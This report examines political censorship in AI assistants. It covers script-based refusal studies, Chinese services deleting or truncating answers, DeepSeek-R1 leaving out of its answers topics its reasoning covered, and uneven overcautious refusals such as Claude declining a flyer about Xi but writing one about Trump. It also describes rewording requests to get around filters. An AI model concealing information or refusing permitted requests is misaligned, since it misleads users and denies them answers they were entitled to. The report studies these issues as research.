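Chinese has two scripts, so researchers can separate the effect of censored text from the effect of language. People in mainland China mostly use Simplified characters, while those in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. For *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt asked seven Western models the same questions in both scripts about censored keywords, dissidents and other sensitive subjects between November 2024 and January 2025.

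In total, the models refused less often in Simplified characters (7,850 times) than in Traditional characters (9,835). If they had learned to refuse from censored text, they should have refused more often in Simplified. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounted for most of the difference, but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more often in Simplified. There is no consistent sign here that Western assistants refuse more when a user writes in the characters used in mainland China.

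The content of the answers was more consistent with Chinese censorship. Four of the seven models gave significantly more neutral answers in Simplified characters than in Traditional. For example, ChatGPT's Simplified answer about the Uyghurs described their language, customs and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, while its Traditional answer covered camps, surveillance and genocide. A mainland reader would have learned much less about the subject from the Simplified answer, even though it was not a refusal. Neutral language can have causes other than censorship, so the sentiment scores are weaker evidence than the ChatGPT example.

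Ahmed and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Urman and Makhortykh, who asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard about the Russian government in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Bard followed known Russian restrictions more closely when the questions were in Russian, and it was prone to false statements about opponents of Putin's regime. Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini, so the result may no longer hold. The experiment still shows that a foreign company's assistant can follow a state's restrictions in that state's language, even where the state does not directly control the company.

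### Possible causes of the refusals

Four explanations could account for these patterns, and more than one may apply to the same model.

Training data is one possible explanation, and it could produce a slanted answer without anyone at the company having intended it. Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that companies use to train models, for 326 websites that follow Chinese information controls, and found material from 325 of them. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2026 study in *Nature* by Waight and others showed that text from state-controlled media can make models' portrayals of the leaders and institutions it promotes more favourable.

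Training data probably isn't the main reason for the Chinese models' refusals. Pan and Xu found large differences between Chinese and American models even when both received the same questions in English. Ahmed and colleagues found no consistent increase in refusals in simplified Chinese, the script that mainland censors affect most. Training data may still contribute, for instance by teaching a model that a subject is dangerous.

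A second possible explanation is caution about named people, but it does not fit the results. Companies have good reason to bar their models from attacking individuals, and a protest flyer about a king or president could trigger such a rule, but the rule should apply to every leader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump, even though the reason given in some refusals was that it did not target political leaders at all. Caution about names also cannot explain the results of Liu and colleagues, whose requests differed only in the cities and the government.

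Legal risk is harder to assess because it could mean risk to the company or to the user. Nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's refusals about the Thai and Cambodian kings referred to laws against insulting the monarchy. The companies in the Board's test also generally tell users to obey local law. A developer might train a model to avoid helping people break the law, and the model could then apply Thai law to someone in Australia. The exceptions for Turkey and Taiwan show that such a model would apply these laws very unevenly.

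A model could also refuse because it has learned that people go to prison for criticising the Thai king. It would then be following the state's restriction to protect the user rather than to serve the state. This makes it hard to separate the view that refusals are censorship from the view that they keep people safe. A warning might be useful to an activist in Bangkok, but it would mainly get in the way of the Board's imaginary user in Australia.

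The remaining explanation is a deliberate political limit. For Chinese assistants, the evidence of intent includes the authorities' own statements as well as the legal requirements. In a report on a 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, the Chinese internet regulator praised companies including 360 for making their models better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

GigaChat and YandexGPT sometimes gave identical replies to different questions, which suggests that someone wrote the reply in advance and connected it to a filter. DeepSeek's online service had a moderation rate of 41 percent on statements about religion in China, compared with about 24 percent for the version that Lipphardt and colleagues ran on their own machines. The online service may add limits to those already in the model's weights. Neither finding shows whether an official ordered the limits or a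 company introduced them to avoid trouble.

The experiments can separate some of these causes. Changing the country shows that the Chinese models' refusals are not just general caution, and asking in English shows that Chinese-language training data alone can't explain them. For the American models, it remains unclear whether the cause is training data, safety training or concern about foreign laws. Outside researchers could help answer this by running the same requests on a model before and after its safety training. They can do this with Llama 4 Maverick, because Meta publishes both versions, but Anthropic and Google don't publish the earlier versions of Claude and Gemini.

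### Versions adapted for a government

A foreign company could also openly agree to a government's limits. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in February that OpenAI was developing a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates with G42, a company chaired by the president's brother, who is also the national security adviser. The version would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line.

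OpenAI planned to keep offering the ordinary version to the public in the Emirates. Where local law prohibited certain content, it would adapt that version too and tell users when a legal restriction affected their request. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone asking about gay rights might see a message that the request violates the law. They would no longer have to guess whether the refusal was political, though they might still object to it.

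These were plans, and their details were unsettled at the time. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* mentions pilot projects with other countries and explains that a public document, the Model Spec, limits what local versions may change. It also commits the company to being transparent about the changes. That commitment would be easiest to check when the assistant refuses and names the law, and harder if a version for civil servants described the monarchy in the monarchy's own terms, because its users would see an ordinary answer.

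## Open refusals compared with omissions users cannot see

An open refusal annoys users but shows them that the assistant has a limit, while an omission they cannot see leaves them satisfied but misinformed. Which is more harmful depends partly on the kind of harm considered.

Refusals seem to damage users' trust more than omissions do. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people liked refusals even less than false answers, so a company that wants contented users has a reason to omit information instead of refusing. But omissions seem to distort users' beliefs more, because people can't make up for a gap they don't know about. Pan and Xu, whom Euronews (2026) quotes, write that censorship by Chinese models may shape users' "very awareness of being censored".

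### Why silence can be bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published work on what people should conclude when someone keeps quiet. Suppose every hotel in a town has an official rating from one to five stars, with equal numbers at each level. A hotel may advertise its rating or say nothing, but it cannot lie. If no hotel advertised, guests would expect the average, three stars. The four- and five-star hotels would gain by advertising, so they do. The silent hotels now average two stars, which gives the three-star hotels a reason to advertise as well. That lowers the silent average to 1.5, and the two-star hotels follow. Only the one-star hotels keep quiet, so a guest who sees no rating can work out that the hotel has one star.

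The argument depends on guests knowing that every hotel has a rating. Suppose that inspectors have visited only half the hotels. Out of ten, five have ratings, one at each level, and the other five are unrated but worth three stars on average. If the one-star and two-star hotels keep quiet, guests face seven silent hotels with an average quality of

(5 × 3 + 1 + 2) / 7 ≈ 2.6 stars

The two-star hotel now does better by hiding its rating than by showing it. Guests still think slightly less of a hotel that shows no rating, but they can't tell the bad hotels from those that have no rating to show. A guest who had never heard of ratings would conclude nothing from a missing one.

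A user who knows that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 can take an assistant's silence about the killings as a sign that it is withholding information, but a user who has never heard of them won't know that anything is missing. Omissions are also hard to notice because an answer contains many other statements and nothing marks where one has been left out.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game where a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts for any one step, but the process did not continue to full disclosure. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of undisclosed information. Senders expected this, and their expectations about receivers were accurate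 on average.

Unlike most users of an assistant, the receivers could see when a sender had disclosed nothing. Their situation was closer to an open refusal than to an omission, yet many were still too trusting. Users of an assistant also get little feedback. A guest who books a hotel that doesn't disclose its quality soon finds out what it is like, but someone who reads an incomplete history of 1989 may never learn what was missing. VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means, which would be difficult for a government responsible for the silence.

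### What people notice in older media

Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, divides Chinese censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means the threat of punishment, which the government directs mainly at journalists, activists and people with large followings. Friction, which Roberts compares to a tax, makes information slower or more expensive to reach, as when a site opens only through a VPN. Flooding means publishing distracting material, and Roberts reports that people working for the government write about 448 million such social media posts a year.

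Friction and flooding affect far more people than fear does, and many never notice them. In a survey of urban residents, only half of internet users knew of the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign sites. Roberts adds that many people who run into censorship may mistake it for a computer problem. Nearly all the Beijing students in Chen and Yang's experiment knew about censorship, so awareness probably varies a great deal with education.

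People who notice censorship often react against it. Roberts's book *Censored* describes an experiment that showed some people a simulated block page when they tried to read an article. Those who saw the block page were more likely to keep reading about the subject and less likely to support internet regulation afterwards. Roberts also compared pairs of similar social media posts in which censors had removed one post and left the other. People whose posts were removed were more likely to keep writing about the topic and to complain about censorship.

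Sudden blocking can have a similar effect on a large scale. When China blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, its users looked for ways to reach it. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, show that the tools they found also opened sites the government had blocked long before.

This seems to conflict with Wenqing Cheng's Weibo survey, which linked notices of censorship with more trust and hidden restrictions with less. But users can report only the hidden restrictions they have discovered or suspected, so the survey cannot measure the effect of those that go undetected. The studies also measured different things. A user might resent censorship and still think better of a platform that admits to it.

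East Germans who could check state news against West German television in 1989 strongly disapproved of the blatant censorship on their own channels. Gläßel and Paula (2019) report this finding in *Sometimes Less Is More*, which covers a period when the country's emigration crisis was growing and state news left out or falsified much of the story. They combined 17,551 approval ratings of state media, from weekly surveys, with daily records of West German news programmes. Only some areas could receive West German television, and its coverage changed from week to week, so they could separate the effect of a conflicting report from the effect of the state broadcasts themselves.

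Omission was therefore risky in East Germany in 1989, at least where a second source exposed it. But the crisis was hard to miss, and people could watch West German news at home every evening. Someone who uses only Doubao has to think of asking another assistant, and may need a VPN to do so.

### Blocking in view of the user

Chinese assistants often withhold an answer in a way the user can see. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. In March 2025, their software typed 80 sensitive questions into each website five times, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. It also recorded the data passing between the service and the browser, so the researchers could compare what the service sent with what appeared on screen.

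A service can block an answer at several points. It can check the question and refuse immediately. It can search the web and then stop before writing anything. Or it can let the model begin its answer, scan the text as the model writes it, and replace the text with an error message if it detects something sensitive.

The check on the question was consistent. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao each blocked the same questions in all five runs, and all four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in Chinese. The check on the answer was inconsistent, because a model words its answers differently each time. In 349 cases a service blocked its answer to a question at least once, but it did so every time in only 29 of them. This check also blocked answers to some innocuous questions. DeepSeek usually deleted its answer to "Who is the leader of China?", apparently because the answer named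 Xi Jinping.

Deleting an answer after it appears reveals more than refusing to give one. The user has watched the model produce the answer before it was removed, which rules out ignorance. If the user asks again and the answer stays on the screen, the limit also looks arbitrary.

Other blocks are easier to miss. When DeepSeek blocked a question, it gave no warning, so the message looked like a refusal the model had written. Baidu's chatbot sent complete answers to the browser but displayed only the beginning, sometimes just a word or two. Slides from Censored Planet, the laboratory behind the study, show an answer about the Cultural Revolution. The user could see only a statement that it changed China from a traditional to a modern culture and from an agricultural to an industrial civilisation. The hidden rest of the answer describes a political movement whose aims included smashing "bourgeois"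 elements. Because the visible part reads as a finished sentence, a user could easily take it for the whole answer and not notice the omission.

Some services warn users without withholding the answer. China Media Project asked Doubao about a bullying incident in the city of Jiangyou that had led to protests. Doubao supplied information but added a warning to talk about something else, so a user would learn both what happened and that the subject is sensitive.

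Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. The study counted overt blocking, and a company that had trained its model to give approved answers would have less need to block them, so Doubao's low figure does not show that it is the frankest of the five. The tests ran outside mainland China, and the services might behave differently inside it.

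### What DeepSeek's reasoning contained and its answers left out

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for omissions by comparing DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with its final answers. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times' archive of censored articles and asked the model, in Mandarin, to comment on each as a social issue in China. For comparison, they used 20 topics unrelated to China's politics, such as global warming.

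Only 12 of the sensitive topics led to an error message or an empty reply. For another 72, about 11 percent, the model's reasoning contained key words from the topic but the answer contained none of them. Neither happened with the comparison topics. These 72 topics mostly concerned criticism of the Chinese government or its leaders, or calls for collective action.

Someone who asks about one subject and gets an answer about another can see the change, even without knowing the cause. To find subtler omissions, Qiu and colleagues fed R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated the result as the answer that the reasoning should have led to. They then compared it with R1's real answer. On topics about specific events, the word "transparency" was missing from 52 of the real answers and "fact" from 58. On broader topics, the real answers more often used words such as "innovation"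 that are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the 72 changes of subject. Two models may word an answer differently without any censorship, and the missing words also included "core" and "dimension", which are not politically sensitive. Qiu and colleagues suggest that such rewording may be harder to detect than a refusal. That is plausible, but they did not test it on users.

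Qiu and colleagues also probably underestimated how often ordinary users encounter open blocking, because they accessed R1 through the developer interface. They found a rate of 2 percent, while Ablove and colleagues, using DeepSeek's website, saw blocking at least once for more than a third of their question versions. The two teams used different questions, and Ablove and colleagues chose theirs to provoke censorship, but the gap is still very large.

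If training text slants a model's answer, even the model's reasoning may give no clue. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on 6,400 examples of Chinese state-scripted news. The retrained model's answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original's nearly 80 percent of the time. After 64,000 examples, its answer described China as democratic, whereas the original's had called it an autocracy. No filter removed anything from these answers, so a user would have seen no deletion or error message.

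### Four replies to one question

Four of the services blocked the question of what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Chinese troops crushed the student-led protests there on 4 June, killing hundreds of people, if not thousands, according to the German broadcaster DW. The table compares four replies to that question. Researchers and journalists recorded the open refusal and the deletion. The official account and the incomplete answer are invented for illustration.

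| Reply | What appears on the screen | A user who knows of the killings | A user who does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | "Sorry, I can't answer your question" | Recognises a limit | Learns that something about the subject is off limits, or suspects a fault |
| Deletion | An account of the killings, then a suggestion to talk about something else | Sees that the model had an answer | Glimpses the event and sees it disappear |
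| Official account | The government ended a political disturbance and preserved stability | Recognises the official line | May accept it, unless the tone sounds scripted |
| Incomplete answer | Students gathered in the square to call for reform, and the protests ended in early June | Can notice the gap | Has no reason to notice anything |

Someone who asks about 1989 by date already knows that something happened then, so an omission can do more harm when the question is broader. Fortune (2025) asked DeepSeek's R1 only about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, and the model began writing about the massacre before the text vanished. Many people on social media reported seeing DeepSeek censor sensitive subjects in this way, though it is unclear how many were in China. If R1 had instead described the square's architecture and parades, a user who knew nothing of 1989 would have seen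 no sign of an omission and had no reason to ask about it.

A suspicious user can sometimes detect an official account by asking the same question again. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, asked DeepSeek twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison. According to its report *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the two replies were almost identical, never named Zhang and praised China's "independent judiciary". Repeated answers can also contradict each other. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen why Qin Gang had lost his post as foreign minister, one answer in five described a normal rotation of officials, while the rest mentioned reports of an extramarital affair.

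Users can also check an answer by asking the same question in another language. When DW asked four questions about Taiwan in Chinese, DeepSeek left three unanswered and answered the other with official slogans. In English, it answered all four at length. These checks take extra effort, and a user who is content with the first answer has no reason to make them.

### Whether users detect omissions

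No experiment seems to have asked people to judge censored AI answers, in censored countries or elsewhere. The closest experiments involve chatbots that mislead people in other ways.

For *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), researchers showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies in 11 scenarios. One reply in each pair used a manipulative technique and the other was neutral. Participants recognised the technique in 83 percent of the comparisons overall. They noticed favouritism towards a brand 91 percent of the time, but opacity about the sources of a model's training data only 44 percent of the time. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were not clearly better at recognising the techniques.

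The participants had a neutral reply to compare, as the Shanghai lawyer had when he put the same question to ChatGPT, but most users see only one answer. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), 15 people tried out what they believed was a new cybersecurity chatbot, without knowing that it would give them some bad advice. They did not easily recognise that it was compromised, especially when the subject was unfamiliar and the errors were subtle. The sample was very small, but omissions should be even harder to catch, because users can at least see and question a false instruction.

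Citations may not help users much in noticing omissions. According to *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, and trust was lower among those who checked the citations more often. A user who checks a source may find that it doesn't support a claim, but won't learn about an event that the source also leaves out. This matters when a service draws heavily on its own company's pages. In the tests by Ablove and colleagues, Baidu's chatbot returned a link to baidu.com 45 percent of the time.

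### What a discovered omission does to trust

A user loses trust over an omission only after detecting it, and some users who detect one may not mind. If *d* is the share of users who discover an omission, *L*<sub>omission</sub> the average trust they lose, and *L*<sub>refusal</sub> the average trust that users lose after a refusal, which everyone sees, the omission costs the assistant less trust when

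*d* × *L*<sub>omission</sub> < *L*<sub>refusal</sub>

Suppose that a refusal lowers a user's trust in an assistant by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and that discovering an omission lowers it by 1.2. These numbers are invented, but they allow for people being angrier about deception than about a refusal. The omission then lowers average trust less than the refusal as long as fewer than a quarter of users discover it, which leaves more than three-quarters with a false picture. Because an omission protects trust best when it misleads the most people, high trust ratings cannot show that an assistant is candid.

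The company's risk of being caught grows with use. If a user had a 2 percent chance of catching each omission, they would have a 64 percent chance of catching at least one in 50. This assumes the chances are independent, which they probably aren't, because someone who knows too little to catch one omission about modern Chinese history will tend to miss the next one too. A crisis could change this quickly by exposing many users to a conflicting account at once, as West German television did in 1989.

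It is unknown how much trust users lose when they discover an omission, but an experiment on manipulation gives some idea. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants dealt with an AI agent that had a hidden incentive. Some received a disclosure of its manipulation, and all learned the true incentive at the end. Even then, those who had received the earlier disclosure rated the agent's advice lower than the others did, by 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations, a small to moderate difference. Trust in AI in general fell in both groups.

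People may forgive an omission that the law requires more readily than manipulation, particularly if they trust the government. But if the result also holds for such omissions, one assistant's omissions could also damage trust in assistants that had been candid. The Shanghai lawyer, who had ChatGPT's franker answer for comparison, did not lose trust in this way.

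## Where users turn after a refusal

An open refusal gives users a reason to look further, unlike an omission they don't notice. They can reword the question, try another mainstream assistant, find a tool with fewer safety limits than the leading commercial assistants, ask a person or a forum, or give up. The harm depends on what they choose. A student asking about 1989 loses only a minute if a second assistant gives a good account, but goes without the information if they give up.

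No study seems to have tracked what people in a censored country do after an assistant refuses a request. The evidence comes from interviews, researchers' tests of assistants, and studies of what people did when websites became unavailable.

### Rewording, switching and asking other people

Rewording the request takes the least effort. Gazzetta's testers got DeepSeek to give advice on labour disputes by using milder language, and one user of an AI boyfriend got around banned words by joking. Asking again sometimes works, because the services that Ablove and colleagues tested blocked their own answers inconsistently, but it did not help when a service blocked the question itself. These tests did not measure how many users persist. Persistence is risky, since Chinese providers are supposed to suspend people who keep entering forbidden material.

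The best testimony about switching to another mainstream assistant comes from the Shanghai lawyer who asked a Chinese assistant and ChatGPT the same political question. But he compared an evasive answer with a franker one and did not describe a refusal. Others in Shanghai decided in advance which tool to use for which topic.

The second assistant may refuse too, as Claude often did in the Oversight Board's tests. A user who tries Claude after DeepSeek might conclude that every assistant has the same limits.

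An assistant's popularity is weak evidence that people switch to it after refusals. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, a WIRED report from June 2026, describes Chinese academics and engineers who preferred Claude to domestic models for the quality of its code. The report does not mention refusals.

Even with usage logs, measuring the effect of a refusal would require a comparison group. Suppose that 12 of every 100 users open another assistant within an hour of a refusal, and that 9 of every 100 do so after an ordinary answer. The refusal would then account for only 3 of the 12 switches. Chinese companies could make an unusually good comparison, because their filters don't always block answers to the same question. They could compare users who were refused with users who asked the same thing and, mostly by chance, got an answer.

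The evidence on asking other people concerns circumvention tools. Most of the users Xue and colleagues interviewed had found tools by word of mouth, and Iranians asked one another on Twitter and Telegram which VPNs still worked. Batke and Edelson describe a cheap black market in China for circumvention services, which people call "airports" because they connect users to the foreign internet. Prices run from 15 to 188 yuan a month. One customer paid an anonymous seller on WeChat and did not know whether the service had a name. Evidently people will rely on strangers for something they can't get openly, but they may find it harder to ask a stranger a political question than to ask for a VPN.

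### Which assistants people can reach

A user who wants to switch to another assistant may find that the state blocks it or that the company behind it refuses to serve the country.

The main public source on state blocking is the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), which collects tests that volunteers run on their own connections. Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) analyses OONI's data for 12 to 25 April 2026. In China, every test of ChatGPT and Gemini failed (12 to 14 tests each), while all 14 tests of Claude succeeded. With so few tests, some Chinese networks may still block Claude. If one connection in five did, 14 independent tests would all succeed about 4 percent of the time.

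The evidence of blocking in Russia is much weaker. Between 3.8 and 8.1 percent of tests there gave abnormal results, which Voidly labels "interference". But it gives the same label to Britain, Germany and the United States, where nobody thinks the government blocks ChatGPT. Voidly also makes a VPN, so it has a commercial interest in reports of censorship.

An earlier and much larger test covered only DNS, the system that turns a site's name into a network address. In *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms*, Berger and Shavitt (2024) looked up 61 AI sites in March and April 2024, using more than 850,000 servers worldwide. Chinese servers gave false addresses for ChatGPT, Hugging Face and Poe, a site that offers many models. They gave correct addresses for Claude and for Bard, which Google had renamed Gemini shortly before. In Hong Kong and Macao, almost all the servers answered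 correctly. Some Russian internet providers blocked the site for Meta's Llama models, but no site was blocked throughout Russia.

China may have started blocking Gemini after that test. But Berger and Shavitt would have missed a block that didn't use DNS, and they tested Bard's old address.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* leaves out mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran, Belarus and Cuba. It includes Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and Turkmenistan, so OpenAI does not exclude countries simply because they censor. In *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, OpenAI warns that people who use its services from unsupported places may lose their accounts, and that it blocks customers who use payment methods from those places.

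Anthropic's list of supported countries, *Where can I access Claude?*, also omits China, Belarus and Cuba. In September 2025 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that companies from Russia, Iran and North Korea could not use Anthropic's commercial services. That month, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic extended the ban to firms anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions. It argued that such firms could be forced to share data or help intelligence services, and might use Claude to develop competing models.

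Google's policy is harder to establish. An older Google help page lists the Gemini web app as available in more than 230 countries and territories. In a June analysis, Voidly (2026) includes Gemini among the services that companies withhold from Russia and Iran. Two versions of Gemini answered the requests that Lipphardt and colleagues sent through VPN servers in China, so Google was not blocking all developer requests from the country at that time.

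| Assistant | China | Russia | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI does not serve it, and the state blocks it | OpenAI does not serve it; no good evidence of a state block | OpenAI does not serve it |
| Claude | Anthropic does not serve it; the site loaded in all 14 tests | Anthropic does not serve it; no good evidence of a state block | Anthropic does not serve it; accounts of state blocking conflict |
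| Gemini | The state blocks it | Google withholds it, according to Voidly | Google withholds it, according to Voidly |

Two of Voidly's pages give different reasons why Claude is inaccessible in Iran. The June analysis treats the network path as open and attributes the block to Anthropic, while the other page cites both heavy state filtering and Anthropic's ban. Both may be right at different times, since Iranian filtering changes quickly.

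### Getting past both barriers

A VPN gets around a state block, but the AI company may still refuse access. According to the WIRED report, people in China can generally use ChatGPT with a VPN, a foreign phone number and a foreign means of payment. Anthropic is stricter, and Chinese users often report that it suspended their accounts without warning despite these precautions. Osawa reports in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that the company has begun asking some customers for an official photo ID and a picture from their phone or webcam. Many people buy access from resellers instead. People who succeed tend to have money, technical skill or a professional need, and a pensioner whose assistant won't discuss the Cultural Revolution may have none of these.

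A page blocked by the state usually fails to load, while a company's ban appears as an error message, a failed sign-up or a suspended account. To someone who has already paid for a VPN, the company's ban may feel like a second barrier, put up by people who say they favour open access. A commenter on ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China, listed the Great Firewall, American companies' restrictions and the censorship of domestic models as barriers facing the same ordinary people, and called the companies' bans "collective punishment". Iranians interviewed for *AI Ethics and Social Norms* also complained about both sanctions and needing a VPN.

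One comment and a few interviews cannot show how common this resentment is. But Anthropic's stated reasons would probably not satisfy users who feel it, because those reasons concern companies that a government might control, and the ban also keeps out students with questions about history.

Chinese companies have seen an opportunity in users' loss of access to foreign AI models. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its new model, Fable 5, worldwide for several weeks because of American export controls. Fortune (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai, which had just released a downloadable model, responded in a post that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal". Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30 percent in a day. The post was marketing, but it may appeal to people who have lost accounts because of a foreign company's security policy. If they move to a Chinese service, they will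 be using an assistant with political limits.

### When a block makes people look for alternatives

China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong. In a sample of users whose posts carried a location in mainland China, Hobbs and Roberts counted an average of 6,368 a day before the block and 3,376 a day afterwards, so about 53 percent kept posting.

Many of those who stayed had to find a VPN. The app VPN Express rose from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China overnight. New Twitter accounts from China increased by more than 600 percent that day, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. Almost 80 percent of the accounts that the newcomers first followed belonged to entertainers or athletes. Yet blocked pages on Chinese Wikipedia also received about 160,000 extra views, including pages about the 1989 crackdown. Hobbs and Roberts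 call this a gateway effect, in which people who wanted their photos back got a tool that also gave them access to other blocked sites.

The political effect was smaller than the rise in sign-ups. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, about three times as many of that week's new Twitter users discussed him as would be normal for a week's sign-ups. But about six times as many people as usual had joined, so each was about half as likely to mention him as someone who had joined in an ordinary week.

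Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect when a block is sudden, the lost service has no good replacement, and punishment for getting around the block is unlikely. China slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely in 2014, which may have given users time to leave gradually. China also made VPNs harder to use in the months after the Instagram block.

A crisis can have a similar effect without any new block. In *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) report that when Wuhan locked down on 23 January 2020, the number of people posting on Twitter in Chinese from within China immediately rose to 1.4 times its previous level. It was still 10 percent higher than before after the lockdown ended. They estimate, very roughly, that 320,000 people joined. By the end of the lockdown, citizen journalists and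 political bloggers had gained 3.6 times as many followers from China as they otherwise would have.

The newcomers read about more than the virus. Views of Chinese Wikipedia's pages on past leaders rose 42 percent more than views of the site as a whole. Relative to each site's total, views of such pages fell by 18 percent on Persian Wikipedia and 10 percent on Russian Wikipedia, neither of which was censored at the time. They rose by 21 percent in German and 17 percent in Italian, so some of the Chinese increase might have happened anyway. The page counts also show readers' language but not their location, and many readers of Chinese live outside the mainland. Still, the Twitter data, which do identify users in China, show a similar pattern.

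More often, people stop looking because a domestic service meets most of their needs. Before the Instagram block, Hong Kong had about 65 times as many daily Twitter posters per internet user as the mainland, where people had Weibo. Batke and Edelson cite estimates that about 30 percent of Chinese internet users circumvented censorship in 2015 and 2018, but only about 3 percent in 2022. The surveys behind such figures are often small or poorly explained, so the true fall may have been smaller. Batke and Edelson attribute the fall mainly to the campaign against VPNs that began in 2017, but also to domestic apps. One person set up a family chat on the foreign app Signal, but it was hard to keep up because the rest of the family's life was on WeChat. The person's mother disapproved of censorship but had no motivation to get around it.

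A refusal by an assistant resembles the WeChat case more than the Instagram one, because the user loses one answer but keeps an assistant that still translates, plans holidays and helps with homework. The Beijing students who ignored foreign news despite having a free VPN suggest that people will seldom go to much trouble to find a single missing answer elsewhere. Users will therefore most likely try the question again or give up, though this is an inference from evidence about websites.

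There are two likely exceptions. One is a crisis, when many people want the same missing information at once and have a strong reason to persist. The other is when someone suddenly loses access to an entire assistant and no domestic one is as good, as when Anthropic suspends a programmer's account.

A gateway effect might also occur without any refusal. Programmers who manage to get access to Claude for coding could then also ask it about censored events, though WIRED's interviews do not show whether they do.

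### Less restricted tools

When the leading assistants refuse a request, a user could run a downloadable model on their own computer or use a service that offers models altered to refuse less. The number of people in China, Russia or Iran who do either is unknown.

Download counts cannot show how many people turn to downloadable models after a refusal. One enthusiast may download ten versions of a model and use none of them, automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, and a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of people. The counts also don't show why anyone wanted the model. Downloadable models are cheap and easy to adapt, so a small business might choose one without ever having had a request refused.

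Censorship makes downloadable alternatives harder to obtain. According to Voidly's June analysis, 16 countries block Hugging Face, including China, Russia and Iran. The list also includes Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, where OpenAI operates, so people there may find it easier to use ChatGPT than to download an alternative. Chinese users can get models from domestic platforms, but these operate under Chinese rules.

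A downloaded model is not necessarily less restricted. DeepSeek's R1 kept its political limits when researchers ran it on their own machines, and the small downloadable models that Liu and colleagues tested also refused many political requests set in China. But running a model at home keeps the question off any company's servers, which may be the main attraction for users who fear surveillance more than refusal.

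### What the alternatives cost

Users who buy resold access may not get the assistant they are paying for. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes an audit of 17 intermediary services that found many substituting other models. On a medical test, a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent, while the real one scored 84 percent. Someone seeking health advice from such a service would trust the answers because they carry the real model's name. The reseller can also read and store every question. Some Chinese developers warn of fraud and blackmail, though Qian could not verify how often resellers sell the records.

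Switching from a foreign assistant to a domestic one brings different risks. If ChatGPT declines a question about a protest and the user takes it to DeepSeek, the question goes to a company accountable to the Chinese government. The reply is also more likely to be wrong, judging by Pan and Xu's comparison of DeepSeek with American models. A refusal meant to protect the user could therefore put them at greater risk.

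A tool that refuses almost nothing will discuss a massacre that the state censors, but it may also give self-harm instructions to someone in despair. People who leave a mainstream assistant because of its political limits also lose its other protections. Small models that run on an ordinary computer tend to contain less factual information, and they may generate false answers where it is missing. There are no figures on how often people in censored countries are harmed in these ways.

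Users who ask other people risk encountering informers or fake software, such as the malicious files in Iranian Telegram channels. But people on a forum can also have more current information than an assistant, as Iranian Twitter users did about Tor.

Users who give up face the least risk from the police and malicious software. They lose little if the question was idle, but much more if they need to know whether an arrested relative has a right to a lawyer. They can also miss more than the one answer. A year after the Wuhan lockdown, about nine in ten of the followers that news agencies, bloggers and activists had gained from China were still following such accounts. People who never got past the censorship missed that later news as well.

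## Ways of refusing that keep users' trust

A company that withholds something from users can choose how its assistant does so. The choice affects both satisfaction, which is how much users like the reply, and legitimacy, which depends on whether they think the withholding is fair. A customer whom a pharmacist refuses to sell antibiotics without a prescription leaves dissatisfied but may still think the rule is fair. If the pharmacist secretly sold the customer sugar pills instead, the customer would be satisfied only until they discovered the deception.

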